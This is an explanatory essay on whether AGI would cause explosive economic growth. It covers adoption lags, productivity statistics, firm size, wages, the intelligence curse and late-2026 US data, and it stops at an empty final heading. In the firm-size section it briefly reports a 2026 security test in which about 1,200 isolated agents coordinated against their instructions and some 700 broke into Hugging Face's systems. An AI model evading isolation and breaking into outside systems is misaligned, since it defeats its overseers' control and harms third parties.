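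The essay argues that the return of 0.32 would fall towards zero as AI researchers multiplied. It may well fall, but after full automation even a small return would be enough to make growth explode. If land accounted for a tenth of production and capital for the rest, any return above 0.1 would be enough. The objection is much stronger if people still do most of the work. At capital's present exponent of about one third, the return would have to be above 0.67, about twice the estimate. On these figures, automating research would raise growth for a time but would not make it explode unless the resulting technology also let machines take over most production. Davidson and colleagues find that less automation would be enough, probably because they use trends from AI, where returns to research have been much higher than in the economy as a whole.

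Outside AI, many experiments also take a fixed time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, with smaller gains in fields such as drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and six to test. If AI designed it instantly, patients would get it after six years instead of ten. A company could test ten times as many drugs at once, but it would need roughly ten times as many volunteers and clinics.

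Scientists already report pressure of this kind. For *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. Yet 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. The survey recorded scientists' impressions and did not count discoveries. A longer list of hypotheses has some value because a laboratory can test the most promising first, but it does not increase the number of experiments the laboratory can run.

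## Allowing for adoption time and for changes in firms and government

Growth models mostly describe what an economy could produce with the technology it has. Actual output also depends on how many firms and households use that technology, and earlier inventions took decades to spread. This delay, the adoption lag, could keep growth near 2 percent for years after AGI arrived. AGI might eventually change the firms and governments that had been slow to adopt it.

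### Four stages between a model and the economy

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. In slides of the same name, Narayanan divides this process into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
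| Products | An AI code editor | Experiments on how much it helps users | Unreliable results, and the last details of making a product work |
| Early adoption | Individuals build simple apps | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised products | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. An AI can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. In surveys that Narayanan cites, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The figures that Korinek and colleagues collected for mid-2026 imply that people use AI for about 1.4 percent of their working time (a tenth of the time on 14 percent of tasks), which is still within that range.

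Narayanan expects the full effects to take decades, especially where mistakes do serious harm. Self-driving cars, for example, needed experience on real roads to become safe, but developers could put them on the road only as fast as they became safe. He expects other kinds of AI to meet the same obstacle because, in his view, they have finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. The rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 suggests that models still had a lot to learn from existing text, although text can't replace a safety record in driving or surgery.

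### What factories had to rebuild

The usual precedent for slow adoption is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Owners built narrow factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and placed machines where the shaft could drive them, even if materials had to travel back and forth between floors. The whole system turned even when only one machine was in use.

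At first, most factory owners who bought an electric motor used it to replace the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and repair one without stopping the others. To do this, they needed new buildings and wiring, workers with different training, and managers who could plan the new layout. Electricity was also expensive at first, so an owner with a sound steam-powered factory had good reason to wait until it wore out.

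Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1900, electric motors still drove less than 5 percent of the machinery in American factories. They drove just over half by the early 1920s, when manufacturing productivity accelerated. David attributed about half of that acceleration to electric motors. Electric power took four decades to show up clearly in the productivity statistics.

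The accounting firm could make the same mistake as the early factory owners, who replaced their steam engines without reorganizing the work. It would do so if software entered the receipts but the files still passed from desk to desk until the owner reviewed them at the end of the year. The firm would gain more if software checked every transaction on the day it happened, leaving little to review. That takes no new building, which is one reason to expect office work to change faster than factories did. But clients would have to send their papers every week, and the staff would have to learn different jobs.

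### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising takes working time before it saves any. Suppose the accounting firm's staff work 2,000 extra hours in one year to redesign how they prepare accounts. Output stays at $600,000 but hours rise from 12,000 to 14,000, so output per hour falls from $50 to about $43. The next year, they serve the same clients in 10,000 hours using the new method, and output per hour rises to $60. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

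Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). The dip is partly a measurement error. The 2,000 hours produced a better way of working, but statisticians count the hours and not the result. Later they make the opposite error, attributing gains from this hidden investment to higher productivity. After counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software, the paper found that US TFP in 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure.

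The J-curve is a good reason not to conclude from a few years of flat productivity that AI has failed. But it can hide only as much growth as firms put into reorganising. For 10 percent growth to be measured as 2 percent, firms would have to divert an extra 8 percent of the economy's output into reorganisation in a single year. The J-curve could therefore hide the extra half a percentage point of growth that AI might add as another wave of automation, but it could hardly hide explosive growth.

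### What a 20-year lag does to fast growth

Cunningham replies that even a long lag would not keep growth ordinary if AGI made potential output, meaning what the economy could produce with full adoption, double every year. He supposes that the economy takes 20 years to close half of the gap between actual and potential output, which he calls a very conservative reading of the historical evidence. It then closes about 3.5 percent of the gap each year:

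new output = old output + 0.035 × (potential output − old output)

If output starts at 1 and potential output doubles to 2, actual output rises to 1.035 in the first year. The table shows later years and the same calculation for potential output that grows by 20 percent a year.

| Years | Potential, doubling yearly | Actual | Potential, growing 20% | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 1.01 |
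| 3 | 8 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 70 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

Cunningham is right about the case he chose, in which potential output doubles every year. Actual output then nearly triples in five years and ends up only about four years behind. If potential output grows 20 percent a year instead, the change takes much longer to show with the same lag. Actual output grows by an average of 2.5 percent a year over the first five years, the same rate as in Cowen's forecast, and its growth does not reach 10 percent a year until the tenth year. A forecaster who saw five years of ordinary growth could wrongly conclude that the threshold claim had failed.

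The reply also assumes that fast-changing parts of the economy can make up for slow ones. Closing 3.5 percent of the gap each year is the same as rebuilding 3.5 percent of the economy with the latest technology and leaving the rest unchanged. After five years, 16 percent of the economy would be new and would produce 72 percent of output. This could happen if the new firms competed with the old ones, because customers would switch. But if the new part consisted of whole industries that relied on the others, as software companies rely on builders, the weak-link formula would apply. With an elasticity of 0.5, output after five years would be only 1.15 times its original level instead of 2.9.

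A lag would also slow the growth of potential output, because the economy has to build the AI workforce's chips and robots out of its actual output.

### Whether AI could do the adopting itself

Unlike any earlier technology, AGI could plan its own installation. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel argues that people overlook the collective advantages of digital workers. An owner could copy and merge them, and Patel expects firms staffed entirely by AI to grow and improve at unprecedented speed. Such firms could take clients from firms that adopted AI slowly, without having to persuade anyone's staff to change.

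Adoption is also slow now in large part because it requires human labour. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work. AGI could do much of that engineering and train the staff. If this shortened the half-life of the gap between actual and potential output from 20 years to 5, output after five years would be 7.7 times its original level if potential output doubled every year, or 1.44 times if it grew 20 percent a year.

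Some delays, such as the time it takes to show that a product is reliable, would remain because they do not come from a shortage of skilled work. To be 95 percent confident that an AI fails less than once in 10,000 cases, an insurer would need a record of about 30,000 cases without a failure. An AI accountant could build up that record in weeks, but finding out whether a medical implant will last ten years would take much longer.

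Law can delay adoption even longer, although Cunningham expects pressure against legal restrictions to grow as they block more output. To hold output to 1.1 times its original level after five years, rules would have to block 97 percent of potential output if it doubled every year, and 56 percent if it grew by 20 percent a year. Narayanan and Kapoor offer air traffic control as a counterexample, since it still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. An airline cannot leave the national airspace to escape an outdated system, whereas an accounting firm might be able to move to another country. A single 20-year half-life for the whole economy is therefore probably too long for office work that few rules protect, and too short for public systems that many people have to agree to change.

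### Replies to the normal-technology view

Scott Alexander co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, which predicts rapid progress towards superintelligence. He objected that the essay hardly discusses AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the obstacles lie outside AI systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their answer is convincing for air traffic control, but much less so for product design and staff training, which are intellectual work.

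Another objection follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's own idea that progress in computing is a "ladder of generality", on which each step lets people apply computers to new tasks with less effort. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell stresses that buying more chips can't speed up the climb. But if each step reduces the effort needed, it should also shorten adoption. A factory owner had to redesign a building to use electric motors well, whereas a user can explain a new task to a language model in a paragraph.

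The view also covers less than its critics sometimes assume. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how people and AI will divide work does not apply to superintelligent AI, which they consider incoherent as people usually describe it. They also say they do not know what will come after the advanced AI they describe. The view is therefore mainly a forecast about the next few decades, not a denial that a machine able to do all work would change how the economy grows.

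Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if AI capabilities improve quickly, so their forecast is hard to refute with news about AI itself. They write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should make anyone more or less sympathetic to their view. Narayanan's later stages do provide a test. If AI's share of working time rose from 1.4 percent to 20 percent within three years, including in hospitals and courts, adoption would be much faster than they expect.

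### What AI might do to the size of firms

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who treat AGI as a solvent that would dissolve human institutions and leave "only pure, undiluted progress". Arguments about institutions are more useful when writers explain which incentive would change, as Imas and colleagues do for firms.

They start from a question that the economist Ronald Coase made famous: why doesn't one giant firm employ everyone? As a firm grows, its workers can specialise, but they also spend more time in meetings, lose information when they hand over work and pursue their own departments' aims. In the model's main example, a firm of *m* workers produces

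output per worker = L × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

L is the firm's competence at its tasks, and *c* is how well its workers coordinate on average. The middle factor is the gain from specialising, which levels off as the firm grows. When *c* is below 1, the last factor shrinks as the firm grows. Output per worker is therefore highest when

*m* = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

| Average coordination | Best firm size |
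|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The formula for a firm's best size does not include competence, so if AI agents become twice as good at their tasks, a firm made up of them produces twice as much but has no reason to add agents. If the agents' coordination rises above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and in a large market one AI-run firm replaces the many smaller ones. Firms that employ people can survive in small markets, where there are too few customers to make a very large firm worthwhile.

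Human workers have limited attention, knowledge they can't easily put into words and their own careers to think about, whereas copies of one AI could share everything they know and pursue the same goal. AI agents are not close to the threshold yet. Imas and colleagues cite estimates in which doubling the number of agents multiplies output by only about 1.4 to 1.6, although these ignore the value of finishing sooner. During a security test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated managed to coordinate, but not on their assigned task. They set up a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages based on false beliefs about how the test was graded, and about 700 of them went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

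Imas and colleagues present these outcomes as scenarios, not forecasts, and say that regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity would probably prevent a single giant firm. They also call the example's formula "a little 'ad hoc'". Firms might even shrink if AI agents make it cheap to find and hire outside suppliers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) treats the effect of agents on markets and organisations as an open question. The model is therefore more useful for choosing what to measure than for predicting how large firms will become.

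Narrow automation changed what people did inside firms, but people still had to coordinate the work. Better communication let some firms grow very large, though human attention was still limited. AI that coordinated well enough could run a firm without people, and human attention would then no longer limit the firm's size.

### Why wages might fall before jobs disappear

The model's example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are weak at both tasks but help everyone work together. Any of them would work for 0.25, but because their skills are scarce, coders and writers each earn 4.15 and coordinators 2.41. When an AI arrives that only just meets the paper's definition of minimal AGI, firms can rent as many copies as they want. Output rises and its price falls, so wages fall to 2.90 for coders and writers and 1.30 for coordinators. Nobody loses a job, because these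 wages are still far above 0.25.

Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets. If AI keeps improving, how jobs disappear depends on whether people and AI work in the same firm. If they do, the firm replaces people gradually. If they work in separate firms, AI-only firms can become cheaper and take the whole market at once. In one version of the example, people refuse to work for less than 1, and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs when AI coordination reaches about 0.85.

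The early evidence only partly fits the model. New companies built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than similar companies, as the model would predict for AI that is competent but coordinates poorly. But in studies that Imas and colleagues cite, junior employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by 7.7 to 19 percent, while starting wages fell by only 4.2 percent. One likely reason employment fell more than wages is that real firms can stop hiring more easily than they can cut wages, whereas wages in the model adjust freely.

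The power loom reduced the pay of hand weavers, but it left other human skills scarce, and workers could eventually move to jobs that used them. If firms could copy an AI to supply almost any skill, the wage premium on many skills would fall at the same time, and workers would have fewer jobs to move to.

### The intelligence curse

Governments could also change if they stopped depending on people's work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies invest in people because people bring in money or can threaten those in power. Suppose a government spends $15,000 on training that raises a worker's pay by $4,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 25 percent, it collects an extra $40,000 in tax. If AI does the job better and the training no longer raises pay, the government collects no extra tax. Its revenue would come from AI companies, and it would have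 more reason to spend on power stations than on schools.

Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A ruler who can sell oil does not need educated taxpayers. Equatorial Guinea and Oman had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around the president controlled the money, and infant mortality fell slowly, from 263 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 109 in 2010. In Oman, where the ruler expanded public services, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 over the same period.

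Oman is also evidence against the simplest version of the argument, because its government invested in people it did not need as taxpayers. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute this to the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would make revolts much easier to stop, and that a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression later. Both points are plausible, but they depend on who controls the surveillance and drones, not on wages.

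Norway is a more important exception. It gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. Drago and Laine attribute this to the strong democracy and competent civil service that Norway had before it found oil, and think few countries could copy it. They also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This weakens the argument as it applies to rich democracies, which would have elections and courts in place before AGI arrived, but offers much less reassurance to people who live under dictators.

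Democracies also support people who bring in little money. They pay large pensions to retired people, most of whom will never earn a wage again, partly because retired people vote. Citizens would therefore have to lose the power of their votes, as well as their economic value, before such a government neglected them. Their votes could gradually lose power if AI companies paid most of the taxes and could threaten to move elsewhere. Drago and Laine also expect competition between states to discourage generous payments, since a country that reinvests less can fall behind.

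If output grew tenfold, a 10 percent tax would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. The main risk would be that people could no longer make a government share that money. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) therefore assesses eleven policies by their effects on people's agency and democratic power as well as on their welfare.

Earlier automation mostly gave governments more reason to invest in people, because industrial economies needed workers who could read and armies needed many healthy recruits. The intelligence curse would reverse that incentive only if machines could replace nearly everyone whose refusal to work would matter, including soldiers, police officers and electricians. Cognitive AGI would remove the bargaining power of many office workers, but electricians could still stop the data centres by striking.

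## Reading economic data for signs of a break

American economic data for late 2026 show fast growth, weak hiring and the lowest labour share on record, but ordinary causes could explain all of this. That does not refute the threshold claim, because no AI yet meets the definition of cognitive AGI, let alone the one that includes physical work. Until one does, both claims predict an economy that looks fairly normal.

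The table compares the latest figures with what each claim predicts for the future. The predictions in the threshold column apply once AGI that can also do physical work has arrived and spread. Investment and interest rates could move sooner, because they depend on what people expect.

| US indicator | AI as another wave of automation | AGI makes growth explode | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2 to 4% a year | Above 10% for years | 4.3% annualised, third quarter |
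| Output per hour | Up 2 to 4.5% a year | Up 10% a year or more | Up 2.4% on the year |
| Labour share | Drifts down slowly | Falls several points a year | 52.7% of business output |
| White-collar employment | Shrinks in some occupations, grows in others | Falls in nearly all | 1.5 million below its old trend |
| Hiring of young workers | Weak in exposed jobs until new tasks appear | Weak in one occupation after another | 7.7 to 19% fewer juniors in exposed jobs |
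| Wages in exposed jobs | Fall in some, rise in others | Approach the price of equivalent computing | Starting pay down 4.2% |
| AI investment | Levels off at a few percent of GDP | Rises to tens of percent | 2.4% of GDP |
| Long-term real interest rate | Stays near its past range | Rises several points, perhaps before AGI | 2.7% in May |

The figures for junior employment and starting pay come from the studies that Imas and colleagues cite.

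### Growth and the building of data centres

Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace, so output rose by about 1.1 percent in those three months.

Growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of 2.2 percent in the second quarter and only 0.2 percent at the end of 2025. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026) had put growth at 4.4 percent a year earlier, so a quarter above 4 percent is not new. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter. Trade policy adds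 to the swings. Importers rushed to bring in goods before new tariffs in early 2025, and measured growth fell to 0.1 percent before rebounding to 4 percent the next quarter.

The main distortion in 2026 is data centre construction, which adds to GDP whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. In the government's first estimate for the quarter, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). But much of that equipment is imported, and GDP counts only domestic production. Net exports took 3.21 percentage points off growth, which a Chinese news report links to chips and servers made in Asia and Mexico (牛, 2026, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*).

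Construction also raises growth only while spending on it increases. The five companies that Wachter and Wachter follow expect to spend $374 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, equal to about 1.2 percent of GDP. If all the building were in the United States and half the extra money went on imports, the increase would add 0.6 percentage points to growth in 2026. If spending then stayed at $755 billion a year, it would add nothing to growth in 2027. Some of the building may replace other construction. Rainey reports that data centres displaced home building, which fell by 3.3 percent, but Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blames the fall on high mortgage rates.

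### Output per hour and the labour share

If AI were saving a lot of labour, output per hour would have to rise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives a preliminary increase of 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on December 8, revises this to 2.4 percent. In the third quarter alone, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020.

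Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by an average of 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. This may simply be a return to normal, since the average since 1947 is 2.2 percent and the 2007 to 2019 period included the financial crisis. The increase of 0.8 percentage points happens to match the central estimate for AI as another wave of automation, but firms hardly used AI in the first half of the period since 2019.

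The economist Jason Furman made a similar point in a September discussion at Harvard with Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, transcribed in Chinese in 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*. Furman saw no clear rise in TFP and was unsure whether AI had added nothing to productivity since 2019 or half a percentage point. McCrory answered that productivity has grown faster in the parts of the economy that use AI heavily. AI would produce that pattern, but productivity in some of those industries, such as software, was already growing fast before AI.

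Output per hour in nonfinancial corporations rose by 5.0 percent over the year, which is harder to call normal. A surge in technology profits may account for part of the gain, because the statistics for this sector measure output from company incomes, and profits per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1 percent.

The labour share is a stronger hint of change. Workers received 52.7 percent of nonfarm business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. On a broader measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income from producing GDP, according to the International Business Times story *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) says this is the first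 time the share has been below half since 1929.

Most of the decline came long before current AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the business measure was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. *US workers’ share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) lists other causes, including globalisation, weaker unions and earlier automation.

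Still, the share fell from 53.7 to 52.7 percent between the first and third quarters of 2026. At that pace, it would fall by 2 percentage points a year, about half as fast as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and inflation could also explain the fall. Hourly wages rose by 3 percent in the year to November, while prices rose by 3.7 percent (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). When prices rise before wages catch up, profits take a larger share of income for a while.

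### Jobs that firms did not create

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, a gap of slightly under 1 percent of all jobs. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) take this estimate from a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to firms hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and lists AI as a possible cause.

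The size of the gap depends on the trend. Firms hired unusually large numbers of office workers in 2021 and 2022, when borrowing was cheap, and needed fewer new ones afterwards. The Federal Reserve also raised interest rates sharply from 2022. These causes explain better than AI does why white-collar employment began to fall in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. They are less convincing explanations for why it had still not recovered more than three years later.

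The latest monthly figures are weak for other reasons too. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The biggest losses Rainey lists were 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality and 13,000 in transportation and warehousing, where language models can do little of the work. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation.

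Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0 percent, because the labour force shrank. It has lost 1 million people in a year. People who lose their jobs to AI and stop looking for work do not count as unemployed, so unemployment can be low even if AI is displacing workers. But retirement and lower immigration would also shrink the labour force. One economist whom Rainey quotes thinks firms have enough work but too few people to hire.

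### A study of young workers

The best-known attempt to separate AI from these other causes is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and grouped occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to the same age group in less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew, and pay changed little.

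The economists compared occupations within the same firm and month, so a company that stopped all hiring because of high interest rates would not affect the result. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the work rather than to help with it, and it remained when the economists excluded technology companies. Their method cannot rule out a cause that affects the same occupations at every firm, such as a surplus of programmers after the pandemic hiring boom. The decline also began before most firms used AI, so AI probably does not explain all of it.

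Other studies disagree about the size of the effect, partly because they measure different things. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, compared firms that did and did not advertise for staff to integrate AI. Junior employment fell at the firms that adopted AI, mostly because they hired fewer people. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records. It found no significant effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours through 2024 and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. In September 2026, McCrory said that unemployment had not risen in the most exposed occupations, although workers in those occupations were more worried about losing their jobs.

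These findings are compatible if AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations but has hardly affected people who already have jobs. Earlier machines had the same effect, so this result fits either claim. The threshold claim would gain support if the decline spread to experienced workers and to the new occupations that displaced people enter.

### What AI investment implies

Wachter and Wachter use company investment to estimate how productive managers think AI has become. If a quarter of equipment wears out each year, the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022 was enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. Their actual and forecast spending from 2024 through 2027 totals $2,452 billion, enough to raise the stock to about $1,670 billion in the first year and maintain it for three more. The companies therefore seem to want 2.7 times as much equipment as before. In the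 model, the most profitable amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity, which implies that AI has made this sector 2.7 times as productive.

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter says the investment already committed would add about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. The yearly gain would be similar to that of the 1990s computer boom, which fits the claim that AI is another wave of automation. The larger scenarios in Wachter and Wachter's model require one or two further booms. They give each a probability of one half because nobody knows how likely it is, so the investment data do not support those scenarios.

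Managers may also be wrong, as they were in the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers then needed, although the cables later became useful. Each company may invest because its rivals do, even if together they build too much. Some of the spending may be a bet on future advances rather than a response to one that has already happened.

The estimate also leaves out other large investors, such as xAI, and any gains to the companies' customers, which makes it too low. Counting all of the 2022 spending as AI investment lowers it further, because Amazon's spending included warehouses. If only half was for AI and the rest stayed constant, the same calculation would give 4.4 instead of 2.7, though for a smaller stock of equipment. The estimate is therefore good evidence that managers expect a boom in their own industry, but weak evidence about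 its size.

AI investment is 2.4 percent of GDP, above the telecommunications boom's peak of about 1.5 percent. Wachter and Wachter point out that the AI boom appears in investment data but not yet in productivity data.

### Why interest rates should rise before explosive growth

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation) to attract savings. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore propose using long-term real rates to forecast advanced AI. They add that rates would also rise if people expected AI to cause human extinction, because savings would then be useless.

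The standard formula is

real interest rate = impatience + η × expected growth

where η, as in Korinek and Suh's model, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If impatience is 1 percent and η is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent, which Chow and colleagues use as their threshold, gives 31 percent.

In data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real interest rates tended to come before faster GDP growth over periods of 10 to 20 years. Real rates calculated from inflation forecasts in 89 countries gave similar results. The evidence comes from economies growing at ordinary rates, and it is weaker than the number of data points suggests because the periods overlap.

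Share prices are a poorer guide. Faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would reduce the present value of those profits. A risk of extinction would also lower share prices.

Wachter and Wachter put the real yield on 30-year US government bonds at 2.7 percent in May 2026. That is not unusually high, since the Treasury's first 30-year inflation-linked bond, issued in 1998, paid 3.625 percent. So investors as a group do not seem confident that growth will explode within 30 years.

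They could still think it quite possible. Suppose growth might jump from 2 to 30 percent in twenty years' time. With η at 1, the formula implies the following rise in the yield on a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end:

| Probability that investors give the jump | Rise in the yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 2 points |
| 100% | 8 points |

The rise is small when a boom is unlikely because investors would value a safe bond's payment most if the boom never came, so that outcome largely determines the bond's price. In Wachter and Wachter's own model, where AI booms are rare, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. An increase that small would be impossible to distinguish from the effects of inflation, government borrowing or central-bank policy.

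Interest rates should also be read cautiously because bond prices reflect what investors believe, and investors may know little about AI. Someone who thought the market was wrong could bet against long-term bonds, but might wait many years to profit. Workers who expect AI to reduce their wages would save more, which would push rates down, while borrowing to build data centres could raise rates even if nobody expected explosive growth. Ordinary rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not confidently agree that growth will explode, but only weak evidence about whether it will.

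### Why quiet data fit both claims

Economic data favour one claim over another only if they would be less likely under the other claim. Someone who expects AGI that can also do physical work in 2035, followed by explosive growth, should expect the 2026 economy to look much as it does. So should someone who thinks AI will never add more than half a percentage point a year to growth. Slow adoption could keep growth ordinary for some years even after AGI arrived.

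GDP also misses some of AI's benefits because it mostly counts what people pay for. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), they multiplied this by 82 million users to get a yearly benefit of $97 billion, most of which does not appear in GDP.

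Paid work can disappear from the figures too. If a client of the accounting firm replaces a $600 set of accounts with $50 of software, statisticians have to decide whether the two are the same product. If they treat them as the same, they record a fall in price, and real GDP rises once the client spends the other $550. If they treat them as different, GDP shows only that the client has switched from one purchase to another. Statisticians also undercount the hidden investment behind the productivity J-curve.

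These omissions are too small to hide explosive growth. The $97 billion in uncounted benefit is about 0.3 percent of GDP. If it doubled every year for three years, GDP would miss about 0.8 percentage points of growth a year. That could hide the whole effect of AI if AI is another wave of automation. It could not hide growth of 10 percent, which would also require far more power stations, machines and buildings, which GDP counts.

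### Readings that would favour one claim

Output per hour is the most useful series to watch. Even the high estimate for AI as another wave of automation implies growth of about 4.4 percent a year, so growth above 5 percent a year for three years, other than in a recovery from a recession, would favour the threshold claim. A labour share that fell by 3 points a year would also favour it, since the fall has averaged less than half a point a year since early 2000, when the share was 63.9 percent (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

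Several indicators together are more informative than any one alone. High interest rates reduce hiring, but they also tend to reduce investment. The end of pandemic hiring would not make output per hour grow faster each year. If machines were replacing people generally, output would grow faster and faster while hours worked fell. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose by 2.6 percent and hours by 0.2 percent, close to the yearly averages since 2019 of 2.7 and 0.4 percent.

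If long-term real interest rates rose by several percentage points across many countries before AGI arrived, without a matching rise in government borrowing, that would show that investors had come to expect a break. AI investment would be stronger evidence if it passed 5 percent of GDP and kept rising while customers paid enough to cover its cost.

The claim that AI is another wave of automation would gain support if white-collar hiring recovered while AI use kept growing, especially if young people were entering occupations that did not exist before. A fall in AI investment would mainly show that companies had expected too much too soon. Ordinary economic growth after the arrival of AGI that could do only cognitive work would be only moderate evidence for the claim, because physical work could still limit output. The strongest evidence would be growth that stayed below 5 percent a year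 for a decade after firms had widely adopted AGI that could also do physical work.

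## Writing a forecast that can be checked

Data from 2026 fit both claims, but later data could support one over the other if forecasters write down now what they expect. A checkable forecast gives a number, a date and the statistic that will be used to judge it. A forecast about AGI should also give separate probabilities for AGI arriving by a certain date and for growth becoming fast once it arrives.

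### What economists expect

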